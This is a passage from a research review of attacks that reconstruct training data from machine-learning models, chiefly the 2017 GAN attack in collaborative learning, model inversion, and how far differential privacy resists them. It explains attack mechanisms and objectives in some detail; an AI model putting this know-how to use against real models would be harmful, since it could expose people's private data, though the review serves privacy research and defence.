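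The comparison does not show which difference between the methods matters most. The GAN has a generator network, which tends to produce smooth and coherent images, whereas model inversion changes pixels directly. The GAN also had access to the model throughout training, while model inversion had only the final version.

Later research suggests that the generator matters a great deal. According to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), attackers since 2020 have first trained a generator on public images, then searched only among the images it can produce. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on deep convolutional networks that recognize 530 people. A separate network recognized the targeted person in 86% of the reconstructions from one model and 90% of those from another. The 2017 finding that model inversion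 fails on convolutional networks is out of date, at least for attackers who have suitable public images. Hitaj and colleagues' attacker trains its generator from scratch, without public images.

A second comparison in the 2017 paper isolates the effect of the invented class. In both versions, the attacker trained a generator against the shared model during training. In the passive version, it kept the generated images to itself, while in the active version it labelled them as the invented class and trained on them. The two participants had no classes in common, and training continued until the model's test accuracy was above 97%. The printed results show attempts to recover the digits 0 and 3. After only 50 epochs per participant, the images were much clearer with the invented class than without it, and learning was faster.

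This is the paper's most direct evidence that manipulating the training reveals more than watching it, but it covers only two digits, and readers again have to judge by eye. It also shows that the passive version reveals something. Li, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *LaDP-FL*, measured how much, using a participant that uploads honest updates and trains a generator on a class it lacks. Their measure, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the features that a standard image network detects in real and generated images, and is 0 when the two sets match. Without noise, the distance was 52.77 on CIFAR-10 and 24.35 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. They did not test an active attacker, so these figures do not show how much an invented class would add.

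### How much depends on accuracy

Hitaj and colleagues noticed that the generator began to produce good images as soon as the shared model's accuracy reached about 80%. This threshold is low for MNIST, where even a participant training alone can exceed it. But they did not systematically measure image quality at different accuracy levels, and 80% may not be the right figure for other data.

They concluded from this pattern that any model that classifies well must contain information about what its classes look like, and that an attacker with access to the model can extract it. A model therefore cannot learn successfully while keeping its data private. Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, tried to avoid this trade-off by looking for training images that would keep the model accurate but mislead the attacker's generator.

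Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much an attacker can extract from a model. Model inversion, for example, failed on an accurate digit classifier. Zhang and colleagues provide a clearer example with their newer attacks. When they trained one of their face recognition models on blends of two photos, with the labels blended in the same proportions, its accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 94.6%, but the share of successful reconstructions fell from 86% to 11%. They attacked a finished model, and an active attacker who influences the training might do better.

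### Averaging and secure aggregation

The 2015 system adds the attacker's changes to the shared model in full, but federated averaging scales them down, to a twentieth of their original size when 20 participants hold equal amounts of data. Wang and colleagues tested the attack under these conditions on the AT&T faces. The generator did not converge, and the shared model's accuracy fell sharply and fluctuated from round to round, which could alert the other participants.

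Wang and colleagues also gave the generated images an inception score, which is higher when a standard classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The minimum score is 1. Real photos scored 1.55, the GAN attack 1.18 and model inversion 1.01. The score is a weak measure of reconstruction because it does not compare the images with the victim's data. One version of Wang and colleagues' own attack, which works from the server, scored 1.61, higher than the real photos. They presented their attack as an improvement on the 2017 GAN attack, so they also had little reason to tune the GAN attack for federated averaging.

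Averaging weakens the attacker's influence, but the attacker can still observe the model. Li and colleagues' passive participant produced recognizable images even though the server used averaging. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a 2025 survey, still lists GAN-based attacks among the threats to federated learning and describes one in which a malicious participant reconstructed images resembling other participants' medical data.

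Hitaj and colleagues argue that secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, does not protect against this attack because it was designed for a different attacker, a server that examines each participant's update. The attacker in the 2017 paper is another participant, who never needs to see an individual update and relies only on the victim's local model having learned. Whatever the victim learns reaches the attacker through the combined model, which every participant has to receive to continue training.

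The argument holds for the attack in their experiments, which used only the shared parameters that the attacker downloaded. Secure aggregation would leave those unchanged. But they assessed Google's system from an announcement and two research papers, and did not test the attack on it. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the averaging of updates in Google's system could hinder an active attacker more than the cryptography would. Secure aggregation may even help such an attacker, because it prevents the server from checking individual updates for signs of manipulation.

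Hitaj and colleagues concluded that collaborative learning can be worse for privacy than sending all the data to one company. With central training, only the company can misuse the data, whereas in collaborative learning any participant can attack any other. The newer inversion attacks weaken this contrast because they work on any finished model whose parameters an attacker can obtain, including one that a company trained centrally and released.

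## What happened when the attack met noisy training

Hitaj and colleagues also ran their attack against training with differential privacy, and it still produced recognizable digits and faces. But the privacy budgets in those runs were so large that the noise guaranteed almost no privacy. With a much smaller budget, neither the shared model nor the attacker's generator learned anything. Other researchers have since extracted class features from models trained with DP-SGD at single-digit budgets and below, although they attacked finished models instead of taking part in the training.

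### The 2017 runs with noise

Hitaj and colleagues ran the noisy experiments with Shokri and Shmatikov's code, including its noisy threshold test, and used the same threshold and range as Shokri and Shmatikov. Two participants trained together, with the same digits or AT&T faces as in the runs without noise, and both downloaded all the parameters in every round. Hitaj and colleagues varied the share of parameters that participants uploaded and tried privacy budgets of 100 and 10 per uploaded parameter.

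The models took longer to converge with noise than without it. Once they converged, the generator produced good images at both budgets. The faces were again noisier than the digits. The evidence is again a set of printed images, with no measure of how much the noise degraded them.

The researchers also added noise in the experiment with 41 participants, in which the attacker had no photos of its own. They describe the results as very good and print a recognizable reconstruction of the victim's face, but they give no privacy budget for this run, so it is hard to know how much noise the attack overcame.

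Finally, they cut the budget to 0.01 per parameter, with both participants uploading and downloading everything. The shared model's accuracy did not improve during training, and the generator failed to produce clear digits or faces.

The table compares the three budgets for the digit model, which has 105,707 parameters including those for the invented class's output. The second column applies to the largest permitted gradient, and the results are worse for smaller gradients. The third column gives the total budget for a participant who uploads every parameter.

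| Budget per parameter | Chance that the largest gradient keeps its sign | Total ε for one epoch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 10.6 million | Good images |
| 10 | 71% | about 1.06 million | Good images |
| 0.01 | 50.03% | about 1,057 | No learning and no clear images |

### Why these runs do not settle the question

Hitaj and colleagues concluded that record-level differential privacy is ineffective against an active attacker. The runs at 100 and 10 are weak evidence for this, because a guarantee with ε in the millions would permit almost any leak. The runs show that the attack still works with some noise, but not that it works under a privacy budget small enough to protect anyone.

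The run at 0.01 doesn't fill the gap, because even its total is far above what people normally accept. More precise accounting brings the 1,057 down to about 21 for one epoch, with δ at 0.00001, but the total rises to about 100 after ten epochs. The noise therefore destroyed the learning at levels well below what a strong guarantee would need. With only two participants, this system probably has no setting that combines a useful model with a meaningful privacy budget, so it was the wrong system for testing whether the attack still works under such a budget.

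Hitaj and colleagues also report no runs between 0.01 and 10, a thousandfold range in which the model must go from learning nothing to learning well. Runs there could have shown whether the generated images deteriorate at the same point as the model's accuracy or earlier. If the images deteriorated first, some amount of noise would protect the class and still leave a usable classifier.

The number of participants also matters. Zhang and Luo point out that with two participants, the attacker receives the victim's gradients directly, whereas ordinary federated learning mixes them with everyone else's. They argue that a defence that works in this harder case should also work in the ordinary one. The argument doesn't apply to attacks, which may succeed between two participants and fail among a hundred. Noise also partly cancels across many participants, so a larger group might have learned something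 at privacy budgets where two could not.

Hitaj and colleagues knew that the privacy budgets were a weak point. They say that Shokri and Shmatikov's ε is very large and that the effect of differential privacy at that level "may be questionable". They accept that stronger guarantees might stop the attack in some set-ups, but expect them to harm the model too. They note that DP-SGD could bring ε down to a single digit. They list showing that this kind of training is ineffective among their contributions, although all their noisy runs used Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 system.

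For DP-SGD, they offer an argument instead. The generator learns only from the shared model, so how the participants added the noise should not matter as long as the resulting model classifies well. This is plausible for digits, since DP-SGD reached 90% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.5, and good images began to appear at about 80%.

But the argument relies on equally accurate models revealing equal amounts of information, and inversion attacks on face recognition models have shown that they don't always. It also doesn't account for the active part of the attack, in which the invented class makes the victim's gradients larger. DP-SGD clips the gradient of every example, which limits how much any one of the victim's images can contribute. Thousands of images of 3s could together still outweigh the noise, but ten photos of one person would be much less likely to, because noise that hides one photo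 is large compared with what ten can contribute.

### Attacks on models trained with DP-SGD

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, tested an inversion attack on models with much smaller budgets. As in the newer inversion attacks on face recognition models, the attacker searches among the images that a GAN trained on public data can produce. The public data need not include the targeted class. The attacker looks for the generator input z that minimizes

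−D(G(z)) − 100 × log p(G(z))

Here D(G(z)) is higher when the GAN's discriminator scores the image as more realistic, and p(G(z)) is the probability the attacked model assigns to the targeted class. The first term keeps the image realistic, and the second makes it look like the target.

The researchers had hoped to test this on their private dataset of 30,000 photos of 1,000 people, but found it difficult to train a useful face recognition model with differential privacy. They instead used DP-SGD to train small networks on the MNIST digits 0 to 4, with 5 to 9 as the public images. With δ at 0.00001 and 40 passes through the data, four noise levels gave privacy budgets (ε) of 9.89, 4.94, 0.98 and 0.10. At the smallest budget, the standard deviation of the noise was 28 times the clipping bound.

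The attacker had a considerable advantage because it already held each private image and only had to fill in the masked centre. To see what the model contributed, Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with a method that filled in the centre using only the public images. They then used a separate classifier, with 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test digits, to check whether each completed image showed the correct digit. They averaged the results over 640 private images, with five random starting points for each.

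The attack beat the comparison method at every privacy budget, including 0.10. Its success did not fall steadily as the noise increased, and was higher at 0.10 than at the less noisy budget of about 1. Since the attacker's public images contained no digits from 0 to 4, the noisy model must have supplied some of the information about what those digits look like.

Compared with the 2017 runs, this is much better evidence that class features can survive a strong record-level guarantee. But it is limited to digits, and the masked images revealed part of the answer. A completed image counted as a success if it looked like the right digit, even if the filled-in part differed from the original.

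An attacker with less information can also get results. In *GAMIN*, Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019) assumed that the attacker can only send images to a finished model and see its outputs, without knowing the network's structure or what the training data looks like. The attacker trains a second network to imitate the model and, at the same time, a generator to produce images that the imitation assigns to the targeted class. An attack took about 320,000 queries on average. The attacker then filters 1,000 generated images and combines them into one, which tends to resemble the average of the class.

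Aïvodji and colleagues tested the attack against differential privacy by using DP-SGD to train a simple digit classifier, which reached 89% accuracy with ε = 2.9 and δ = 0.00001. The imitation matched the model's answers about as well as it did without differential privacy, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. It assigned 96% of the generated images to the intended class, down from 100%. A third measure, on which lower is better, worsened from 0.08 to 0.16. The researchers concluded from these figures and a survey of human volunteers that differential privacy did not prevent the attack.

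The attack was not very reliable even against the same type of classifier trained without noise. Volunteers identified the digit from the reconstruction in 49% of cases. They always recognized the 3 but recognized the 9 only 8% of the time. Yet the reconstructed 9 scored well on the third measure, so the automatic scores are a poor guide to what a person can see in the images.

Both studies support the mechanism that Hitaj and colleagues proposed, in which a model that has learned to recognize a class can guide a generator towards that class despite record-level noise. Neither study replicates their attack, because the attackers in these studies did not take part in training, did not add an invented class and could not make a victim's updates more revealing.

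### Later tests in federated settings

In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) reran the 2017 attack and eight server-side attacks under more realistic conditions, using federated averaging without noise or any other defence. Most of the server-side attacks failed to recover recognizable images, often because their designers had tested them on the gradient of a single image or batch.

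The 2017 attack, the only one of the nine that a participant carries out, worked on MNIST. With ten participants, the generator produced clearly recognizable 3s after three rounds. With 100 participants, the images were much worse but still recognizable. The attack failed on CIFAR-10, although Zhu and colleagues had not tuned its settings for those images.

The attack did better here than in Wang and colleagues' test on faces with averaged updates, which did not converge, perhaps only because digits are much easier. Zhu and colleagues did not run a passive version for comparison, so it is unclear how much the manipulation contributed. Averaging over 100 participants leaves little of the attacker's changes, and the generator may have learned mostly from improvements in the shared model. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the poorer images to each participant, including the attacker, having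 less data for its own training. Several participants could also hold the same digit, so a reconstructed 3 need not resemble any one participant's handwriting.

Like Wang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues consider the attack unrealistic because it needs an extra output for the invented class. They conclude that no existing attack can effectively expose participants' images without breaking the protocol or adding such an output to the model.

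*FedInverse* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested an attacker that needs no extra output. The attacker trains honestly and runs inversion attacks on the shared model it receives, including the attack from *The Secret Revealer*. In one experiment, 100 participants trained a digit classifier, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker had images of the digits 5 to 9 and tried to reconstruct 0 to 4. In another experiment, five participants trained a model to recognize 1,000 people.

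Wu and colleagues report that the attacks revealed other participants' data in both cases, but some of the generated digits were wrong. The basic version sometimes produced a 9 instead of a 4 because the attacker's public images included 9s but no 4s. Adding a term that encourages varied images improved the results. Two defences designed against model inversion failed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but neither was differential privacy. The attacker is also passive, so the attack's success does not show that manipulating the training would reveal more.

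*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) ran a variant of the GAN attack against eight types of model, but its tables measure the damage to the shared model, not what the attacker learned. In one setting, the attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 94.5% to 91.7% and a random forest's from 77.7% to 55.1%. Other participants might notice the random forest's drop but could easily miss the convolutional network's.

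Surveys disagree about how well noise protects against the GAN attack. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) calls the attack remarkably resilient to record-level differential privacy and repeats that it works as long as the privacy budget allows the model to learn. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* instead recommends differential privacy because noise makes it harder for the generator to converge. Both descriptions fit the 2017 runs, depending on the budget. Zhang and Luo also cite the 2017 paper as showing that noise has little effect on such attacks, so their statement adds no independent evidence.

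A more informative experiment would have every honest participant run DP-SGD with a single-digit ε while the attacker trains on an invented class. Repeating it without the invented class, at several levels of accuracy, would show how much that class helps the attacker when the noise gives a meaningful privacy guarantee. Hitaj and colleagues did not run this experiment, and Zhu and colleagues repeated their attack only without noise.

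## Why class features survive noise that hides single records

Record-level noise only has to hide the effect of one record, but the effects of all the records in a class add up. If the noise were large enough to hide the class, the model could not learn to recognize it. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz expected their attack to work with any form of record-level differential privacy as long as the model still learned, and the attack failed when heavier noise stopped the model from learning. They did not calculate how the noise compares with what a class contributes.

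### The claim about accuracy

Hitaj and colleagues write that the attack "relies only on the accuracy of the discriminative model" and not on the values of its gradients. The attacker computes the gradients the generator needs from its own copy of the shared model, without adding noise. Noise in the victim's uploads can affect the generator only by changing the shared parameters.

They consider leakage from accurate models a property of machine learning in general. A support vector machine stores some of its training examples as part of the model, and a Gaussian process stores all of them. A deep network's parameters depend on the data less directly, but they still summarize it.

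For DP-SGD, the argument has four steps:

1. The noise has standard deviation σC, where C is the most that one clipped record can contribute, and it does not grow with the number of records.
2. Records of the same class have features in common, so part of each record's gradient points in a shared direction, and these parts add up.
3. The model learns the class only if the sum of these parts outweighs the noise over the whole of training.
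4. A model that classifies the class well therefore contains a pattern that the noise did not hide, and an attacker can search for images that match it.

The last step is the weakest, because a model may need much less information to recognize a class than an attacker needs to reconstruct it.

### Signal and noise in one training run

Suppose DP-SGD trains a model on the 60,000 images of MNIST with a noise multiplier σ of 4. Each step uses a random 1% of the images, or about 600, of which about 60 are 3s. Assume that a tenth of the length of each clipped gradient lies along a direction that all 3s share. The real share varies, and a tenth is only an illustration. In one step, the class and a single image compare with the noise as follows:

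all 3s: (60 × 0.1C) / 4C = 1.5

one 3: 0.1C / 4C = 0.025

Along the shared direction, the class signal is 1.5 times the noise, while the signal from one image is a fortieth of the noise. Only noise along this direction can hide the 3s, and it is a small part of the total because the noise spreads evenly over all directions. In a model with 100,000 parameters, the noise has a total length of about 1,265C, more than 200 times the 6C that the 3s contribute, so the update as a whole still looks like almost pure noise.

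The difference grows over repeated steps. If the shared direction stays the same, the class signal grows in proportion to the number of steps, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. The class signal is 15 times the accumulated noise after 100 steps and 150 times after 10,000 steps. A single image takes part in only about 100 of the 10,000 steps, so it contributes 10C in total, compared with accumulated noise of 400C, and its ratio is still 0.025.

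The result depends strongly on how many records share the pattern:

| Records sharing the pattern | Average number in each step | Signal relative to noise after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 25 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 150 |

Under these assumptions, a pattern must appear in about 40 records for its signal to be as large as the noise. Ten photos of one person would fall well below that threshold, while the 6,000 images of the digit 3 in MNIST are far above it.

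These settings give ε = 1.26 with δ = 0.00001 under the more accurate 2016 accounting. The guarantee has to cover a worse case than the table does. In that case, one record's whole gradient points in the same direction every time, and the ratio for that record would be 0.25. Someone who knew the direction and everything else about the training run could guess correctly whether the record was in the data about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

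In real training, the shared direction changes as the model learns, and gradients shrink once the model classifies 3s confidently, so 150 is probably too high. But training also corrects some of the noise. If the noise moves the parameters far enough that the model starts to misclassify 3s, their gradients grow and push the parameters back. Hitaj and colleagues similarly observe that if a model is accurate, the noise must be under control.

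The same arithmetic suggests how an invented class could help an active attacker. When the model is confident about the victim's 3s, their gradients might shrink to a hundredth of C. The class signal in one step then falls from 1.5 to 0.015 times the noise, because DP-SGD adds as much noise to small gradients as to large ones. An invented class that makes the model less confident could bring the signal back towards 1.5, though clipping would stop it from going much higher. The manipulation could therefore matter more with noise than without it, but this is a prediction from a simple model of training, not an experimental result.

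The calculation also fits an attack in *The Secret Revealer* that extracted digit features from a model trained with ε = 0.10. Zhang and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 28 and batches of 256 images, with about 51 of each digit. If a tenth of each gradient is common to all images of the same digit, the class signal is 0.18 times the noise in one step. Over 40 passes through the data, or about 5,000 steps, the accumulated signal grows to about 13 times the accumulated noise.

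### What the guarantee says about groups

Differential privacy also limits how much a group of records can change the result. Suppose D and D′ differ by k records instead of one. Adding or removing those records one at a time turns one dataset into the other in k steps, and each step changes any probability by a factor of at most e^ε. For δ = 0, this gives

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy protects a group of records less strongly than a single record, a property called group privacy. If one photo has ε = 1, ten photos of the same person have ε = 10, and the maximum factor by which they can change the probability of any output rises from 2.72 to about 22,000. To bring the group's ε back to 1, each photo would need ε = 0.1, which takes roughly ten times as much noise.

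When δ is not zero, the later steps multiply the δ from the earlier ones, and the bound becomes

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the added term is 0.13 for ten photos. It exceeds 1 for 13 photos, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

Gaussian noise protects groups better than this general formula suggests. In the MNIST example, ten records whose gradients always point the same way could shift the result by about 2.5 standard deviations. An attacker who knew everything else could correctly guess whether all ten were in the data about 89% of the time, whereas the general formula would allow near certainty. The group is still much less protected than a single record, for which the attacker would be right 55% of the time.

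Aïvodji and colleagues point out that preventing model inversion is similar to hiding the membership of every item in a class, which would require group privacy and make the model less useful. When the group is an entire class, this loss of usefulness follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a model labels a new 3 correctly 1% of the time when its training data contains no 3s. If the training algorithm hides all the 3s as a group with ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding them to the data can raise that rate to at most 2.7%. No algorithm can both hide whether the data contained any 3s and reliably learn to recognize them from that data. But an algorithm may be able to hide one participant's 3s and still learn to recognize 3s if many other participants also have some.

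### A theorem about prediction and inversion

Zhang and colleagues proved a more general connection between how well a model predicts and how much an attacker can learn from it. They divide an image into a sensitive part s, such as the centre of a face, and a remaining part r, such as the hair and background. The label y is the person's identity. The predictive power of the sensitive part under a model f is

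U_f = average of [log p_f(y | s, r) − log p_f(y | r)]

Here p_f is the probability the model gives the correct label, and the average is over the sensitive parts that really occur with this label and background. If the model gives Alice 1% from the hair and background alone but 90% from the whole photo, that photo contributes log 90, or about 4.5.

The attacker knows y and r and wants to know which sensitive parts are likely. Bayes' rule gives the attacker's best estimate:

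p_f(s | y, r) = p(s | r) × p_f(y | s, r) / p_f(y | r)

The first factor describes which faces are plausible with this hair and background, and the attacker can learn it from public photos. The rest comes from the model. Taking logarithms and averaging over the true distribution turns the model's part into U_f. The distance between the attacker's estimate and the truth, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is therefore a constant minus U_f. If one model has at least as much predictive power as another for every label, the best attack on it is at least as accurate.

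The proof is short because the definitions already contain most of the argument, but its assumptions are strong. The attacker must have a good estimate of p(s | r) and extract all the information in the model's probabilities, whereas a real attack searches for a few images and can get stuck. Predictive power also differs from accuracy, which only measures how often the correct label ranks first, so two equally accurate models can have different values of U_f.

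The theorem holds however the model was trained, so noise can weaken the best attack only by reducing the model's predictive power. This supports the 2017 claim if we replace accuracy with predictive power in it. The theorem is about the distribution of sensitive features in a class, not any particular training record.

In experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of training data and switched two common training techniques on or off. Their attack generally worked better on models with higher predictive power. But they measured predictive power as a difference in test accuracy, not in log probability, so the experiments test the theorem only indirectly.

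### Learning a class without memorizing records

An earlier analysis found that models are more vulnerable to inversion when they overfit, meaning that they do much better on their training data than on new data. Zhang and colleagues explain that that analysis assumed a different attacker, who already knows the overall distribution of the data and wants a sensitive feature of someone in the training set. DP-SGD helps against that attacker because it limits overfitting to individual records, but it doesn't stop a model from learning what most members of a class have in common. Zhang and colleagues even suggest that learning less from each record could help the model learn general features. This might explain why their attack did better at ε = 0.10 than at about 1, but they did not test it.

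Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested whether memorization alone makes inversion possible. They trained a face recognition model with randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorize each photo's label. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training photos and 0.1% on new ones. The inversion attack failed, producing images much further from the target's photos than it did against a normally trained model.

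They also deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photo before training. The model still reached 91.0% accuracy, and 59% of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with 63% for an ordinary model with 91.7% accuracy. The attacker's generator, trained on public photos, already produces complete faces, so the attacker only needs enough information from the model to choose among them. Neither experiment used differential privacy, but both support the idea that inversion depends on shared features more than on memorized records.

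### How closely leakage follows accuracy

In *MIBench*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared many inversion attacks under the same conditions. They attacked versions of one face recognition network with different levels of accuracy. Most attacks did better on the more accurate versions, although the results of some older attacks fluctuated. As in most such studies, an attack counted as successful if a separate classifier, trained on the same people, identified the target in the generated image.

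The trend is weaker across different types of network. The table shows two of the strongest attacks, PPA and PLGMI, on models trained to recognize 530 people.

| Network | Image width in pixels | Test accuracy | PPA success | PLGMI success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 64 | 87.8% | 26.3% | 46.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 64 | 98.2% | 84.4% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 224 | 92.2% | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MaxViT | 224 | 94.6% | 52.2% | 32.2% |

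The more accurate network leaked much more with small images, but with large images, MaxViT was more accurate than ResNet-152 and leaked less under all eight attacks Qiu and colleagues tried on both.

How a model is trained also affects how much it leaks. Negative label smoothing, a defence that changes the target probabilities used in training, reduced the attack's success from 82.6% to 32.0% in one test by Qiu and colleagues. The defended model was also slightly more accurate, at 86.9% compared with 86.1%, which seems to contradict the idea that accurate models must leak.

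However, the attack may have been badly suited to the defence. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed PPA's loss function and made its search steps ten times larger. On one dataset, success against negative label smoothing rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Success against an undefended model rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, so the defence still helped, but much less than it had against the standard attack. Of the 26 combinations of model and dataset they tested on ResNet-152, 25 leaked more under an adapted attack.

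Measured success rates can also be too high. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that the classifiers used as judges often accept images that look nothing like the target. In one test, the judge accepted 89% of such images but less than 1% of ordinary photos of other people. They instead asked Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, whether each generated image showed the same person as four real photos. In a check with real photos, Gemini recognized 94% of matching pairs and rejected 96% of non-matching pairs. Under this test, PPA's success rate against one network fell from 91% to 28%, and no attack reached 80% in any of the 27 set-ups they examined.

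This also casts doubt on the MaxViT result. In Ho and colleagues' own runs of PPA, the classifier judged 79% of the images from MaxViT and 87% of those from ResNet-152 successful, but Gemini accepted about 30% from each. The apparent difference between the networks may therefore come partly from the choice of judge. Human judgments also differed from the classifier's in a survey of 160 people by Qiu and colleagues. On large images, PLGMI scored slightly higher than PPA with the classifier, but participants chose PPA's images as among the most similar to the target 56% of the time, compared with 33% for PLGMI's.

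### What an accurate model can leave out

A classifier can be accurate by relying on patterns people cannot see. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can alter these patterns and make the classifier choose the wrong label. An adversarially robust model withstands such changes, which usually means it relies more on visible features.

Torp and colleagues compared 18 face recognition models, some undefended and others trained with one of three defences. Robustness predicted the success of inversion almost perfectly, and ordinary accuracy added little once they controlled for robustness. But with only 18 models, the effect of accuracy is very uncertain. A one-point increase in accuracy could go with attack success up to about one point higher or lower.

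They then trained five models to rely on invisible patterns and compared them with five ordinary ones. PPA's success rate fell from 84% on the ordinary models to 6.5% on the defended ones. The defended models were easier to fool with small changes. The 6.5% comes from the standard attack, so an adapted one might do better. Smith and colleagues later found that robustness also predicts leakage fairly well across a wider range of defences and training methods, provided the attack is adapted and a robust classifier is used to evaluate it.

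These results make it less certain that an attacker can reconstruct a class from a model that recognizes it. The model must learn patterns that distinguish the class, but a person may not be able to see them. For example, when Zhang and colleagues applied the original model inversion method to face recognition networks, they got unrecognizable images that the networks classified confidently. More complex networks can also be harder to invert. In Aïvodji and colleagues' survey, volunteers recognized 55% of the digits reconstructed from the simplest classifier but only 21% of those from the most complex one. None of these experiments used differential privacy, so they do not show whether noise would lead a model to learn visible or invisible patterns.

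A model can have high overall accuracy without having learned every class. If ten of 60,000 training images show one person, a model could misclassify that person every time and lose only about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy on similar data. Hitaj and colleagues' claim therefore has to refer to accuracy on the targeted class, not overall accuracy.

Noise can also hide rare features within a class that the model recognizes well. In the MNIST example, the general shape of a 3 appears in about 6,000 images, but an unusual flourish might appear in only 20. If a tenth of each gradient is again shared, the flourish's signal after 10,000 steps is half the noise. A generated image could then show a typical 3 without the detail that identifies the writer. Noise should also limit what an attacker can extract by inventing a class, starting with details that only a few records share.

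## Whether reconstructing a class violates anyone's privacy

Record-level noise doesn't stop an attacker from learning what a typical member of a class looks like, and researchers disagree about whether that is a failure of privacy. Hitaj and colleagues write that their attack leads to severe privacy violations in many cases, even though it recovers no training image. Melis and colleagues reply that a useful classifier has to reveal something about its classes. Melis's co-author Shmatikov had helped design the system that Hitaj and colleagues attacked, and had already asked in a 2017 lecture whether such an inference breaches privacy.

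### Training images and other images of the same class

Melis and colleagues argue that something counts as a privacy breach only if the attacker learns more about the training examples than about other members of the same classes. A generated 9 does not meet this standard because all 9s look alike, so it resembles 9s outside the training data as much as those in it. The same applies to a model in which each class is one person, since a generated face looks like every photo of that person, whether or not the photo was in the training data.

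To show what happens when the members of a class vary more, they ran a GAN attack on a model that classifies face photographs by gender, and targeted the class "female". The images show a generic female face, and nobody could tell from them whether the training data included a photo of a specific woman. In their view, similar results for digits simply show "that ML works as it should".

They also point out that no evidence shows the GAN in the 2017 attack can distinguish a training image from another image of the same class. The 2017 experiments were not designed to test this. Hitaj and colleagues matched each generated digit with the closest training image, but not with the closest image from an equally large set left out of training. If the training images were consistently closer, the generator would probably have learned something specific to them.

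In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) count as leakage only what an attacker can learn about the training data from a model and could not infer from models trained on other data from the same distribution. Anything else the attacker learns is knowledge about the population, which they regard as the model's benefit. Suppose an attacker uses a model trained on handwritten digits to generate an image of a 3. The attacker could generate much the same image from a second model trained on 60,000 different digits, so the image is not leakage. It would be leakage if only the first model revealed that a particular oddly shaped 3 was in its training data.

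The definition is harder to apply to a face recognition model with a class for Alice, because "the same distribution" could mean new photos or new people. If the comparison data consists of other photos of the same people, the second model also reveals Alice's face, so her face doesn't count as leakage. If it consists of photos of other people from the same city, the second model reveals nothing about her, so her face does count.

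### General facts about a population

The argument that learning general facts is not a privacy breach predates the attack. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, showed that useful databases cannot in general meet this goal. Suppose exact height is private, and an attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but if a database gives the average as, say, 66 inches, the attacker learns that Gross is 64 inches tall, whether or not her own height is in the database.

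Their proof generalizes the example. Let w be a list of answers that the database provides and the attacker could not have guessed, and let y be a private fact, both written in bits. Someone who knows both can derive a random-looking key r from w and give the attacker y ⊕ r, which is y with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. The attacker needs the database to work out r and flip the same bits back to recover y. A more elaborate version works even if the database's answers are slightly inaccurate. Dwork and Naor concede that such an attacker is arguably contrived, but the proof shows that usefulness itself is the obstacle, because any database from which people can learn enough new information can supply the key.

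Differential privacy therefore makes a more modest promise, which covers only the difference one person's data makes. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains this with a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may raise a smoker's premiums in response, and the smoker may decide to quit. Both effects are the same whether or not the smoker took part, so by this standard the study did not leak the smoker's information. Dwork (2011) uses the same example and attributes the harm to the finding rather than to the smoker's participation.

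The issue came up again in 2021 in a dispute over the US census. The Census Bureau had published data demonstrating the noise it planned to add to the 2020 results. Kenny and colleagues used this data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions seemed as accurate as those based on the 2010 data, and the researchers concluded that the noise might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They argued that the prediction reflects a statistical relationship, and that a person who moves house or changes their name may get a different prediction. Calling it a breach, they wrote, would "define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) has a similar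 objection to measuring privacy by how much a release changes an attacker's beliefs, since that would make every general discovery a violation.

### When a class feature is a personal fact

Hitaj and colleagues do not claim that every reconstructed class is a breach. They write that the results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations", depending on what the victim's device contains:

- If it contains ordinary medical records, the attacker generates generic records and may learn nothing of interest. If all the records are from cancer patients, the attacker generates patients who don't exist but who all have cancer, which may be a violation in some contexts.
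- If it contains speech recordings, the attacker generates babble, but the babble might still reveal the speaker's language or sex.
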